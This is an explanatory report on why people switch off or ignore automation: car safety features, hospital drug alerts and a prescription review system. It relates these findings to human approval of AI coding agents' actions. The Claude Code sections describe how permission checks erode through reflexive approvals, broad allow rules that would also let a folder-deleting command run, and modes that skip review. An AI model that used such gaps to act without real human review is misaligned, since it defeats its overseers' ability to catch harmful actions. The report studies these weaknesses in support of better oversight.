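# Why users switch off or ignore automation, and what that means for human oversight of AI agents

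## What counts as switching off, ignoring or under-using automation?

Automation is technology that does part of a job a person would otherwise do, such as gathering information, making a decision or controlling a process. Much of it exists to protect people. For example, a car may steer itself back towards its lane, and a hospital's prescribing software may warn that two drugs interact. People often leave such systems off, switch them off or carry on despite their warnings, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have documented this for decades. The same habits now matter for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. A common safeguard against harmful actions by an agent is to have a person review its requests and refuse them if necessary, but this works only if the person reads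 them.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the field most of its vocabulary, and defines use as a person's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a clear example, an experiment by Lee and Moray in which volunteers ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. The volunteers could run each of the plant's three subsystems automatically or by hand.

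Misuse is relying on automation more than its performance justifies, for example by not checking it. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt. According to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, the automated navigation system had malfunctioned and the ship had drifted off course for 24 hours. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents in the United States, listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system first among the causes.

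Disuse, the opposite failing, means not using, switching off or ignoring automation that would have helped. On January 4, 1987, a Conrail freight train ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at 120 mph or more. The collision killed sixteen people. The freight train's leading locomotive had a whistle to alert the crew to the signals displayed in the cab, but somebody had muted it. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94* (1988) lists the muting only as a contributing factor. It gives the probable cause as the engineer's impairment from marijuana, together with the failure of the railways and their regulator to put automatic safety backup devices on every train on the line.

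Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who have to work with it. In November 1995 the Washington Metro told its controllers not to let train operators take manual control except in an emergency. On the snowy night of January 6, 1996, trains began sliding past station platforms. One controller told investigators that he had asked his superintendent several times to allow manual operation and had been refused each time. At about 10:40 p.m. a train overran Shady Grove station, continued for about 470 feet and hit a parked train. The collision killed the moving train's operator. The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111* (1996) attributes the accident to the transit authority's management, which had made automatic operation standard in all weather before it fully understood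 the control system's limits.

Dzindolet and colleagues define disuse as failing to rely on an automated aid when relying on it would have brought a better result. By this definition, a driver who turns off a sensor that beeps at shadows and never at other cars is not disusing it. Counting the people who switched off an aid therefore doesn't measure disuse without also knowing how well the aid worked.

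### Four behaviours behind one number

Figures on non-use also tend to combine behaviours that have different causes. Some people never turn a feature on, and may not know they have it. Others disable it, usually after living with it for a while. Others keep it on but override it, meaning they see an alert and go ahead anyway. For example, one doctor might override a drug-interaction warning because the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble, while another, at the end of a long shift, dismisses the same warning without taking it in. The hospital's records would show the same thing in both cases, although only the first doctor made a decision about the patient.

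Sometimes a single statistic lumps together different actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 62% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have either run the agent with its approval requests switched off or told it to stop asking about some type of shell command. The first removes nearly every check, while the second may remove just one.

### Hits, misses and silence

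When a smoke alarm sounds during a fire, that is a hit; silence during a fire is a miss, and sounding when there is no fire is a false alarm. The remaining case, silence with no fire, is by far the most common. Designers trade misses against false alarms when they decide how much smoke should trigger the alarm. Missing a fire does more harm than a false alarm, so they have reason to set the threshold low. The proportion of alerts that are false then depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the hazard is present. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say that designers often fail to consider the base rate when they choose the threshold.

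A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is harder to classify. The alarm is false if the hazard is fire but correct if the hazard is smoke, so two studies of the same device can report different false alarm rates depending on what each counts as the hazard. An alert that is technically correct but gives the user no reason to act is called a nuisance alert. The distinction makes little difference to the cook, and both false alarms and nuisance alerts can contribute to alert fatigue, the decline in appropriate responses as people meet many alerts.

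People also respond to an alarm in two ways. They comply with it when they act on an alert, and they rely on it when they treat silence as an all-clear and get on with something else. A person can do either without the other. For example, someone who ignores a home alarm every time it sounds can still sleep soundly because the house has one.

### From proposed command to approval

The same vocabulary fits the permission prompt, a request that a person allow or deny one action before an agent takes it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives a routine example, the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. Suppose a developer has asked for a change to some software and the agent proposes this command as its next step. The program stops before running it, displays the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and a line stating that the command requires approval, and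 then asks whether to proceed.

The developer has four possible answers:

- yes;
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`;
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place;
- no.

A plain yes runs the command once. A plain no stops the agent's turn, but if the developer types a reason with it, the agent receives the reason and keeps working. Three of the four answers let the command run, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts.

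Choosing "Don't ask again" creates an allow rule, a saved setting that lets a type of action run without a prompt. Claude Code normally saves the rule to a settings file in the project, so it also applies in later sessions. The rule's scope depends on its wording. A rule for `git log *` covers only commands that display a project's history, whereas `git *` covers everything the version-control program git can do. Anthropic warns in particular about tools that execute whatever follows them. A developer who allows `devbox run *` for some routine job also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, an instruction to delete the working folder. Claude Code checks deny rules, which forbid an action, before rules that force a prompt, then checks allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches.

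Allow rules change what a developer can infer from the absence of a permission prompt. Without them, a shell command that runs unprompted in Claude Code's Manual mode is normally from a built-in list of harmless commands, such as listing the contents of a folder. Once the developer adds allow rules, it may be any command that matches a pattern they approved weeks ago.

Bypass mode goes much further and runs almost everything without asking. Anthropic advises developers to use it only in an isolated environment, such as a container, where the agent cannot damage the host machine. Developers must accept a warning the first time they turn it on, but the program saves their acceptance and skips the warning in later sessions. The mode still asks before running a few commands, notably those that would delete the home folder or the root of the disk. Developers can turn off even these prompts with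 a setting that has "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY" in its name.

Defaults have also changed. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March, Claude Code still required approval by default for every file write and shell command. Interactive sessions now start in Auto mode by default, and a model allows or blocks actions in place of a person. To get the routine prompt for `npm test`, a developer now usually has to choose Manual mode.

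A prompt involves the person while the agent is working. People can also oversee an agent before it starts or after it has finished, and Claude Code has a setting for each. In plan mode the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and in most set-ups it cannot edit anything until the developer approves. Another mode lets the agent edit files freely, and the developer can then read the diff, a line-by-line list of what changed. A plan may be short enough to read properly, but the agent's later commands can depart from it. A diff shows the actual changes, but the developer reads it too late to stop an email the agent has already sent. Approving a plan can also remove approval at a later stage, because one option on the plan screen both approves the plan and starts auto mode.

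### Disuse and misuse in one click

Suppose the developer presses yes without reading the prompt. This is disuse of the check, because the developer passes up a chance to stop a bad command. It is also misuse of the agent, because the command runs without anyone having looked at it. These failings occurred separately in the accidents at sea and on the railway. The Royal Majesty's officers trusted a machine too much, while the crew at Chase ran without a warning that might have helped them. With a permission prompt, the two failings occur together, because neglecting the check is the same act as trusting the agent.

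This makes the problem hard to fix, because the natural remedy for misuse is more checking, and in this design more checking means more prompts. Most of those prompts are for harmless commands, so people learn to stop reading them. The result is approval fatigue, a form of alert fatigue in which the alerts are requests to approve an agent's actions.

The permission prompt is a poor alarm, and most of its alerts are nuisance alerts. A smoke alarm sounds because there is smoke, but in Manual mode a prompt for `npm test` appears because the command falls outside the exempt list, and a command that wipes a database can bring up much the same box. One can therefore object that "disuse" is the wrong word here. But the prompt also gives the user a chance to read the command, and reading it would have helped.

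A better objection is that approving commands without reading them may be sensible. If the agent's commands are nearly always fine, reading each one takes time and rarely changes the decision, and neither label fits the approval of a single harmless command. The labels do fit the habit, because a developer who has stopped reading will also approve the rare command that should have been rejected. Whether the habit is reasonable depends on how often such commands come up, how much damage they do, and how many of them a careful reader would have caught.

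### How anyone can tell

Telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, covers huge numbers of people doing real work, but it doesn't show whether they read a prompt before clicking. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. But a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve all of them if every command were safe. Timing each answer would help a little, though a user can approve a familiar command quickly without being careless.

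Direct observation gets closer to what users actually do. An observer in the passenger seat, or a camera, can show whether lane-keeping is on and whether the driver glanced at the warning. The method is expensive, so samples are small, and people tend to behave better when someone is watching. Accident investigations are also a form of observation, but they are severely biased because they focus on the trains that crashed. One crash doesn't show how many other crews ran with a muted whistle without crashing.

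Surveys can reveal motives, which logs and cameras don't record, but they mostly measure attitudes. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance, such as whether the user has time to switch the automation on. Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant experiment partly supports this distinction. The experimenters made a subsystem fail periodically, and theory predicted that trust would drop sharply after each failure. Yet even after failures, the volunteers rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session. Survey respondents may also misremember turning a safety feature off, or prefer not to admit it.

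Researchers can be certain which alerts were real only in an experiment, but the experiment's design can determine whether people appear to over-use or under-use automation. Dzindolet and colleagues compared studies in which participants looked at about 200 slides of military terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with an automated detector as an aid. When participants saw the detector's verdict first, they erred on 27% of the slides where it was wrong and 13% of those where it was right. The researchers interpreted this as more misuse (relying on the detector too much) than disuse (relying on it too little), though participants may have got some of that 27% wrong without the detector. In other studies, participants saw the verdict only after answering. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own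 answers or the detector's, and 81% of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate still chose their own.

The two sets of studies differed in what they measured as well as in the order of events, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, nearly the same task produced over-reliance in one design and under-use in the other. A permission prompt seems closer to the design that produced over-reliance, because the person sees the agent's proposal before forming a view of what to run.

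Another weakness is that the stakes in a study differ from those in real work. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. This gave the study a known right answer, which telemetry cannot provide. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, had no project of their own at risk, and knew someone was evaluating them. In real work, people may read more carefully because the files are theirs, or less carefully because nobody is assessing them.

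## How often do drivers switch off safety features?

Cars provide some of the best field data on disuse because they usually save the driver's settings, which researchers can look up. Lane departure warning beeps or vibrates when a car drifts out of its lane without signalling. Lane departure prevention, or lane-keeping assist, also steers or brakes slightly to bring the car back. Automatic emergency braking brakes when the car is about to hit something ahead. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed but slows down behind other traffic. Intelligent speed assistance displays the speed limit and warns drivers who break it.

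In most studies, few drivers switch off emergency braking. Estimates of how many switch off lane systems range from under 15% to more than half. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers made observations or questioned drivers.

### Settings in cars at the garage

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, has several times sent observers to dealership service departments to check which features were on in cars that customers dropped off. The main studies covered only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so if a system was off, someone could have switched it off months earlier.

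*Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2016, lane systems were switched on in 51% of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers. Front crash prevention, which covers collision warnings and emergency braking, was on in 93%, and blind spot monitoring in 99%. Drivers therefore did not object to safety features in general. An earlier study of Hondas, described in IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), found the same pattern, with lane departure warning on in only a third of the cars and forward collision warning on in all but one.

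A likely reason is that lane warnings go off more often than collision warnings, which are rare in normal driving. A lane warning sounds whenever a driver deliberately changes lanes without signalling. Many drivers do this, and they then hear an urgent noise about something they already know.

Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated this check in 2023 on 2,384 vehicles at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. Lane systems were on in 87%, ranging from 56% for Kia to 99% for Mazda. However, "on" includes cars whose owners had kept the warning but turned off the steering. About a quarter of the cars that could steer themselves back into the lane had that function off, with only the warning on in 11% and the whole system off in 13%. Among Fords, warning-only was the most common setting.

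Front crash prevention was on in 96% of vehicles, up from 93%, but the later figure comes from only 293 vehicles. The observers left out most of the newer cars because those cars either don't let drivers switch the feature off or switch it back on at each start. In 3% of the 293, the owner had turned off emergency braking but kept the warning. The 4% with everything off were all Ford F-150 pickups. Ford lets F-150 owners switch the feature off in case they mount something like a snow plough on the front.

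Speed warnings had the widest gap between two versions of one feature. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that visual warnings were on in 71% of vehicles, while audible warnings were on in only 14% of the vehicles that offered them. The low audible figure may partly reflect factory settings rather than American drivers rejecting the sound. Of the 763 vehicles with an audible option, 744 were Volvos or Mazdas, and the sound was on in 16 of the other 19, which were Hyundais and Kias. The owner's manual for one 2017 Mazda model lists the speed limit display as on by default and the warning as off. If Mazda used the same settings across its range, many of its owners never had the warning on.

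Drivers' acceptance of the alert also depends on how far over the limit they are when it sounds. On the Mazda and Honda models whose factory settings Cox and colleagues could check, the warning starts as soon as the car exceeds the limit. In a separate IIHS survey, 80% of drivers said they would accept a sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% at 1–2 mph over. Among drivers at the dealerships, those who had the sound on were more likely to have chosen a threshold of 10 mph or higher.

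### Why more lane systems were on in 2023

Only 44% of the vehicles in the 2016 sample could steer or brake to stay in their lane, compared with 99% in the 2023 sample. Steering correction does some of the steering that a warning would leave to the driver. In 2016, cars with steering correction were 35% more likely to have their lane system on than cars that only gave warnings.

Many manufacturers also replaced beeps with a vibrating seat or steering wheel. In the 2016 sample, vibrating warnings were on somewhat more often than audible ones (54% versus 46%). The control had also moved from a button to a settings menu in about half of the 2023 cars. The Volvo XC90, the only model in the 2016 sample with a menu, had its warnings on in 86% of cases, far above the average.

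These explanations are plausible, but the later study supports them less strongly than its size suggests. After adjusting for manufacturer, vehicle age and other factors, Cox and colleagues estimate that cars with steering correction were 54% more likely to have the system on than cars with only a warning. But their sample contained just 22 warning-only cars. The warning was on in one of the ten Hyundais and all twelve Mazdas.

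The evidence on vibrating alerts has a similar problem. Hyundai and Kia, the only brands that still relied mainly on sound, had the lowest rates of drivers leaving the feature on (63% and 56%), but another difference, such as how smoothly their cars steer, could explain the gap. A federal field test that Cox and colleagues cite is more persuasive because drivers could choose between alerts in the same car. They preferred the vibrating seat to the beep by nine to one.

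Cars with a menu rather than a button for the lane system were 15% more likely to have it on, after the same adjustments. Mazda sold both designs, and among its cars the menu made almost no difference. The system was on in all 254 Mazdas with a menu and in 99% of the 452 with a button, but rates that high left hardly any room for a difference to appear. The Mazdas with menus also had a button that turned the system off for a single trip, and the observers didn't record how often drivers pressed it.

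The rise from 51% to 87% also partly reflects which cars the observers saw. Mazda and Volvo, which both had very high rates, made up 60% of the sample, and observers spent twice as long at their dealerships as at Ford and Honda ones. Among the other 942 cars, the rate was about 73%. That is still a large increase, and rates rose for Ford, Honda and Volvo individually, so the mix of brands can't account for all of it.

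Nobody assigned drivers to one design or another, so other changes over those seven years could have contributed. Drivers had time to get used to the technology, and the systems may have worked better. In an earlier IIHS comparison, drivers most often left on the lane systems that intervened sooner and prevented more drifts. IIHS credits both better design and growing acceptance.

A higher rate of use doesn't necessarily mean drivers are happier with the system. Drivers who dislike it but don't bother to search a menu for the setting to turn it off count as users, as do drivers who leave the warning on and ignore it.

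### What drivers report

Surveys usually find higher switch-off rates than the American inspections did. The largest is MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), done for the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs. It collected 13,374 responses through the clubs, 92% of them from Germany, Austria and Denmark. In it, 30.7% of respondents said they switch lane-keeping off and 29.7% said they don't use it, though the two groups may overlap. Only 12.8% said they switch off adaptive cruise control, and 69% said they use it often or always.

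Professional drivers show a similar pattern. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports on a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 truck drivers. About 59% do not use their assistance systems continuously, and nearly one in five switch them off frequently. Drivers were again most likely to turn off lane-keeping (56%), compared with 16% for speed assistance and 5% for emergency braking.

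Which?, the British consumer organisation, surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025 and weighted the answers to match the national population. It found that 54% turned off at least one of five features at least some of the time. Speed assistance was the most commonly turned off (46%), followed by lane-keeping (42%). Unusually, 34% said they turned off emergency braking.

In *Observing user perception and usage of ADAS from a survey in Italy*, Carboni, Deflorio and colleagues (2025) at the Politecnico di Torino analysed an Italian survey of 9,078 drivers from September 2023. Only 9% of those who knew of driver assistance said they deliberately deactivated it. The question offered five answers, from "no knowledge" to "conscious use", so drivers who sometimes used a feature and sometimes switched it off had to pick one. Many respondents also didn't have the features in their cars, which lowers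 the percentages. Of those who said they either used or deactivated emergency braking, about 9% deactivated it.

In Australia, the insurer IAG surveyed 2,024 drivers whose cars have assistance features. Hines's *New IAG study* gives the main result as 60% turning them off, but also reports that 57% use them regularly. These figures add up to 117%, so at least 17% of drivers must do both. According to the IAG report, as quoted by Insurance News, almost half turn features off "on a regular basis". A rival insurer, Suncorp, reports in *New AAMI Crash Index research shows one in five drivers disabled their car's safety features* that only 20% had disabled any features.

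The table compares results for the two features that most studies include. The Italian percentages are out of all 8,166 drivers who answered the questions on individual features, including drivers whose cars lacked those features.

| Source | What counts as off | Lane systems | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Off when an observer checked | 13% | 7% |
| MdynamiX | Driver actively switches it off | 30.7% | Not asked |
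| ETSC | Truck driver turns it off | 56% | 5% |
| Which? | Owner turns it off at least sometimes | 42% | 34% |
| Carboni and colleagues | Driver knows the feature and deliberately deactivates it | 14% | 5% |

The share of drivers who switch off lane-keeping varies too much between studies for a single figure to be meaningful. The ranking of features is much more consistent. In every study that covered both, drivers switched off lane systems more than emergency braking. This held across several countries and among truck drivers as well as car owners.

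### Reasons for switching off

Drivers who switch off lane-keeping most often complain about how it intervenes. In the FIA study, 54.4% of those who gave a reason disliked its interventions, 32.8% considered it unreliable and 27.9% disliked its warnings. Half of the British owners who turned it off called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. One of them, Eileen, 75, told Which? that her Hyundai corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to get past parked cars. She found it terrifying to have "the steering wheel suddenly spin".

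Her complaint shows why the type of road matters. A car that steers itself back towards its lane helps a dozing driver on a motorway but gets in the way of one steering around a parked van. European drivers in the FIA study were much less satisfied with lane-keeping on country roads than on motorways, and MdynamiX notes that country roads are also where the system could prevent the most harm. Switching it off for a narrow road may be sensible, but forgetting to switch it back on is disuse, at least where it would have worked.

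Italian drivers who switch off driver-assistance features most often said they wanted full control of the car. This was the reason given by 58% of those who deactivate emergency braking and 61% of those who deactivate adaptive cruise control. For every feature, 12% or fewer said they didn't trust the technology. Carboni and colleagues nevertheless treat the wish for control as a sign of low confidence, but a driver may believe that a system works well and still dislike having it brake for them.

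Carboni and colleagues found that only 4% of drivers who deactivate lane-keeping mentioned control, compared with 57% for emergency lane-keeping, which does a very similar job. They attribute the difference to a low response rate on the lane-keeping question, so the 4% is weak evidence of what drivers think.

False alarms mattered most for the features that brake or steer in an emergency. About a third of the Italians who deactivate emergency braking complained of them. Most of the British owners who turned off speed assistance felt they didn't need it. Some Italians also believed they could keep to the limit unaided, but their main reason was again the wish for full control, which 44% mentioned. Drivers who think they don't need speed assistance may be wrong, because many drivers speed, but they aren't objecting that the system doesn't work.

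Lack of training comes up repeatedly. Among the German truck drivers, 32% had received no briefing on their systems and 45% had relied on informal instruction from colleagues. In the FIA study, drivers who felt very familiar with lane-keeping gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.49 out of 5, compared with 1.80 among those unfamiliar with it. Danish drivers were the most satisfied and the least likely to have skipped learning about the systems altogether. MdynamiX infers that informing drivers would improve acceptance, but the cause could run the other way, because people who dislike a feature have little reason to learn how it works.

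IAG tested the effect of experience more directly by taking 50 people on a supervised drive with six assistance systems. The share who reported no barriers to using them rose from 8% (four people) before the drive to 18% (nine people) after. Most participants still had some objection after an expert had shown them the systems, and lane-keeping annoyed them most, according to WhichCar. Better instruction may help, but it seems unlikely to make up for a system that people find unpleasant to drive with.

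### How accurate are speed-limit readers?

Drivers who say that a system is inaccurate are sometimes right. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles for safety, drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles to see how well they recognised speed limits. European rules require a system to show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a 250-mile test. All three cars met that standard on Thatcham's roads, but they did worse when the testers counted how often each car displayed the right limit after the limit had changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives these results:

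| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because long stretches of road with one limit make up most of the distance score. Suppose a car drives 38 miles on a motorway, then two miles through a village where the limit changes four times. The display could show the wrong limit throughout the village and still score 95%. The driver would remember those errors, because the village is where the display was supposed to help.

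The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but larger errors. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that all three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 mph and 100 mph. If the cruise control also uses the reading, such an error can make the car brake or accelerate sharply.

Thatcham's chief engineer for these systems, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that this inaccuracy is why people turn speed assistance off. The tests can't establish that, because they measured what the cars displayed, not what owners did. Drivers more often say that they don't need the feature, and in Italy fewer worried about misread signs. But the two reasons are hard to separate, because a driver whose car has just displayed a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone may well decide that they don't need its help. The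 tests also affect what counts as disuse, since a careful driver might be no worse off without a system that gets one in four speed limit changes wrong and beeps each time.

### Why surveys and inspections disagree

An inspector records whether a feature is off at one moment, while survey respondents usually describe a habit. Suppose 42% of owners, the British figure for lane-keeping, switch it off on three trips in ten. An inspector would then find it off in about 13% of cars, which is the rate at the American dealerships, so both results could be correct.

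Counting drivers who switch off "at least one" feature raises the number further, because each extra feature on the list gives a driver another chance to be counted. Wording also matters, and even similar questions can produce different answers. Two months after the Which? survey, the British road safety charity Brake found that 35% of 2,016 drivers had switched off at least one safety feature, compared with 54% in the Which? survey.

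The cars and roads also differed. IIHS looked only at systems that stay off once a driver switches them off. New cars in Europe must switch emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping back on at each start, so drivers who dislike them have to turn them off on every trip and are likely to remember doing so. Lane-keeping also probably works less well on British and Austrian roads than in the suburbs of Washington.

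Each method also reaches a particular kind of driver. Customers at the American dealerships didn't volunteer for a study, which avoids volunteer bias, but dealership service customers are not typical of the country's drivers, and the area is richer and more urban than average. The Italian respondents were 91% male, with an average age of 58, and half considered themselves experts on cars. Surveys sent through motoring clubs may attract members with a grievance or a special interest.

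Drivers can also be mistaken about their cars' features. MdynamiX cites a survey in which 89% of drivers knew they had cruise control but only 25% were aware of lane-keeping assist. Such confusion might partly explain why the British figure for emergency braking, 34%, is far above every other estimate. Some owners may have been thinking of a collision warning or a parking sensor.

Drivers' predictions about their own behavior are even less reliable. In the IIHS survey about speed warnings, more than 60% of drivers said they would keep an audible alert on if their car had one, but observers found it on in 14% of cars. The factory settings and the low thresholds probably explain part of the gap, but it is also easier to approve of a warning before having to listen to it.

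Reagan and colleagues avoided some of these problems by surveying owners whose cars they had also inspected, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's memory of switching a system off. Owners who had their lane systems off were more likely than those who had them on to regard the warnings as distracting and unnecessary, although some may have formed that opinion only after switching the system off.

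## How often do doctors, pilots and security analysts override alerts?

Drivers get little training in their cars' safety features, and nobody checks whether they use them. Doctors, pilots and security analysts train for their work and answer for their decisions, but they also disregard many alerts. Doctors override about four in five warnings about drug interactions. In European radar data, pilots correctly followed only 38% of collision-avoidance commands within eight seconds. Neither figure shows how many of those responses were mistakes, and experts who reviewed doctors' overrides often found them reasonable.

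### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record. It interrupts the doctor with an alert if, for example, the drug interacts with another the patient takes or is related to one on their allergy list. The doctor can usually change the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a menu.

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-drug interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Override rates show little sign of having fallen over the past 20 years. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites early studies with rates of 88%, 95% and 58%,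 and recent ones with 91%, 94% and 96%. At the hospital it examined, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

Override rates can be even higher for allergy alerts. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) compared those alerts with the patients' records. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the drug listed as the allergen, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy.

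Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to safely suppress 52% to 70% of these alerts. They assume that patients who received a drug tolerated it, which a record of the dose alone can't confirm. But if they are even roughly right, most of the overrides did no harm, and the alerts mainly took up prescribers' time.

### Which overrides are mistakes?

Researchers assess whether an override was justified by having pharmacists or doctors review the patient's chart and compare the decision with clinical guidelines. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For interaction alerts alone, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%.

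Some of this variation reflects the kind of alert. Nanji and colleagues give figures for several kinds in a study of outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011, which Poly and colleagues include. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and assumes that the overrides the reviewers examined were typical.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides considered appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
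|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Preferred-drug list | 85.0% | 57% | 37 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts but made far fewer mistakes in doing so. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate would therefore prioritize allergy alerts, even though doctors most often went wrong when overriding interaction alerts.

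The reviewers' standards probably matter too. Two teams studied overrides in intensive care during some of the same months of 2016. Wong and colleagues considered 82% of overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate, while Rehr and colleagues considered none appropriate. Reviewers within a single study usually agree closely, so the disagreement more likely comes from different criteria or mixes of drugs than from careless reviewing.

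Even doctors who frequently override alerts may have good reasons. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings. The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and considered 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. But of the other 158, more than a quarter put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about a fifth put them at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin.

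Few studies check whether overrides harm patients. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research that links inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug. It is also unclear how much heeding the alerts helps patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the alerts' effect on patients as unproven, and its search of research from 1990 to 2024 found only eight eligible controlled studies.

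### Reminders, warnings and blocks in Shanghai

Whether a doctor changes a prescription also depends on what the system requires before the order can go through. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai that issued 2.56 million outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024. Its software checked each one against a set of rules and flagged 123,914 of them, or 4.8%. The hospital used three levels of alert:

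| Level | What the doctor has to do | Flagged prescriptions | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Doctors ignored practically every reminder. The difference between 1% and 54% doesn't reliably measure the value of making them respond, because the levels covered different errors. The reminders included alerts that a drug didn't suit the recorded diagnosis, which the hospital had downgraded, while alerts about doses were mostly warnings. A doctor may have a good reason to prescribe a drug for an unusual purpose, and a wrong dose is easier to correct. Nobody assigned the same error to different levels at random, so we can't tell from the study how many of the ignored reminders would have succeeded as warnings.

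One children's nasal spray also accounts for much of the warnings' success. The hospital's ordering software set a default dose of two, meaning two sprays in each nostril, which is right for an adult. The checking system treated the same number as two sprays in total, which is right for a child aged 3 to 11. Doctors who left the default in place therefore prescribed these children twice the recommended dose, and no alert appeared. Pharmacists spotted the mismatch and changed the rule in April. Detected dosing errors for the spray rose to 3,022 in May, up from two to four a month.

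Over the year, the system flagged 17,729 prescriptions for a wrong dose of this spray, and 85% of them were never issued. If all of these alerts were warnings, the success rate for the hospital's other warnings was only about 43%. Override rates also can't reveal the danger of missing alerts. Before April, doctors had almost none to override, and anyone who took that as an all-clear was relying on a check that didn't work.

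Doctors who wanted to keep a prescription after a warning had to write down a reason. If no pharmacist was online, the prescription then went ahead. Otherwise, the system sent the prescription and the reason to a pharmacist, who had 30 seconds to answer. The prescription went ahead if the pharmacist approved it or didn't answer in time. If the pharmacist refused, the doctor could revise the prescription or write another reason and issue it anyway.

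This second check caught very little. Only 1,384 prescriptions, about 1% of those flagged, went to pharmacists for review. The 30 seconds ran out in 295 of these cases (21%), and 221 of those prescriptions went ahead. When pharmacists answered, they approved 80% of the prescriptions. They disapproved of the other 220, but doctors rejected 60 of those decisions and issued 58 of the prescriptions anyway.

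The time limit keeps a busy clinic moving, but if a distracted pharmacist doesn't respond in time, the prescription goes through as if they had approved it. Records that counted only completed prescriptions would not distinguish a missed response from a deliberate approval. In Claude Code, the agent instead waits at a permission prompt until the developer answers. That is safer for any single action, but it gives a developer who wants the work to continue a reason to press yes.

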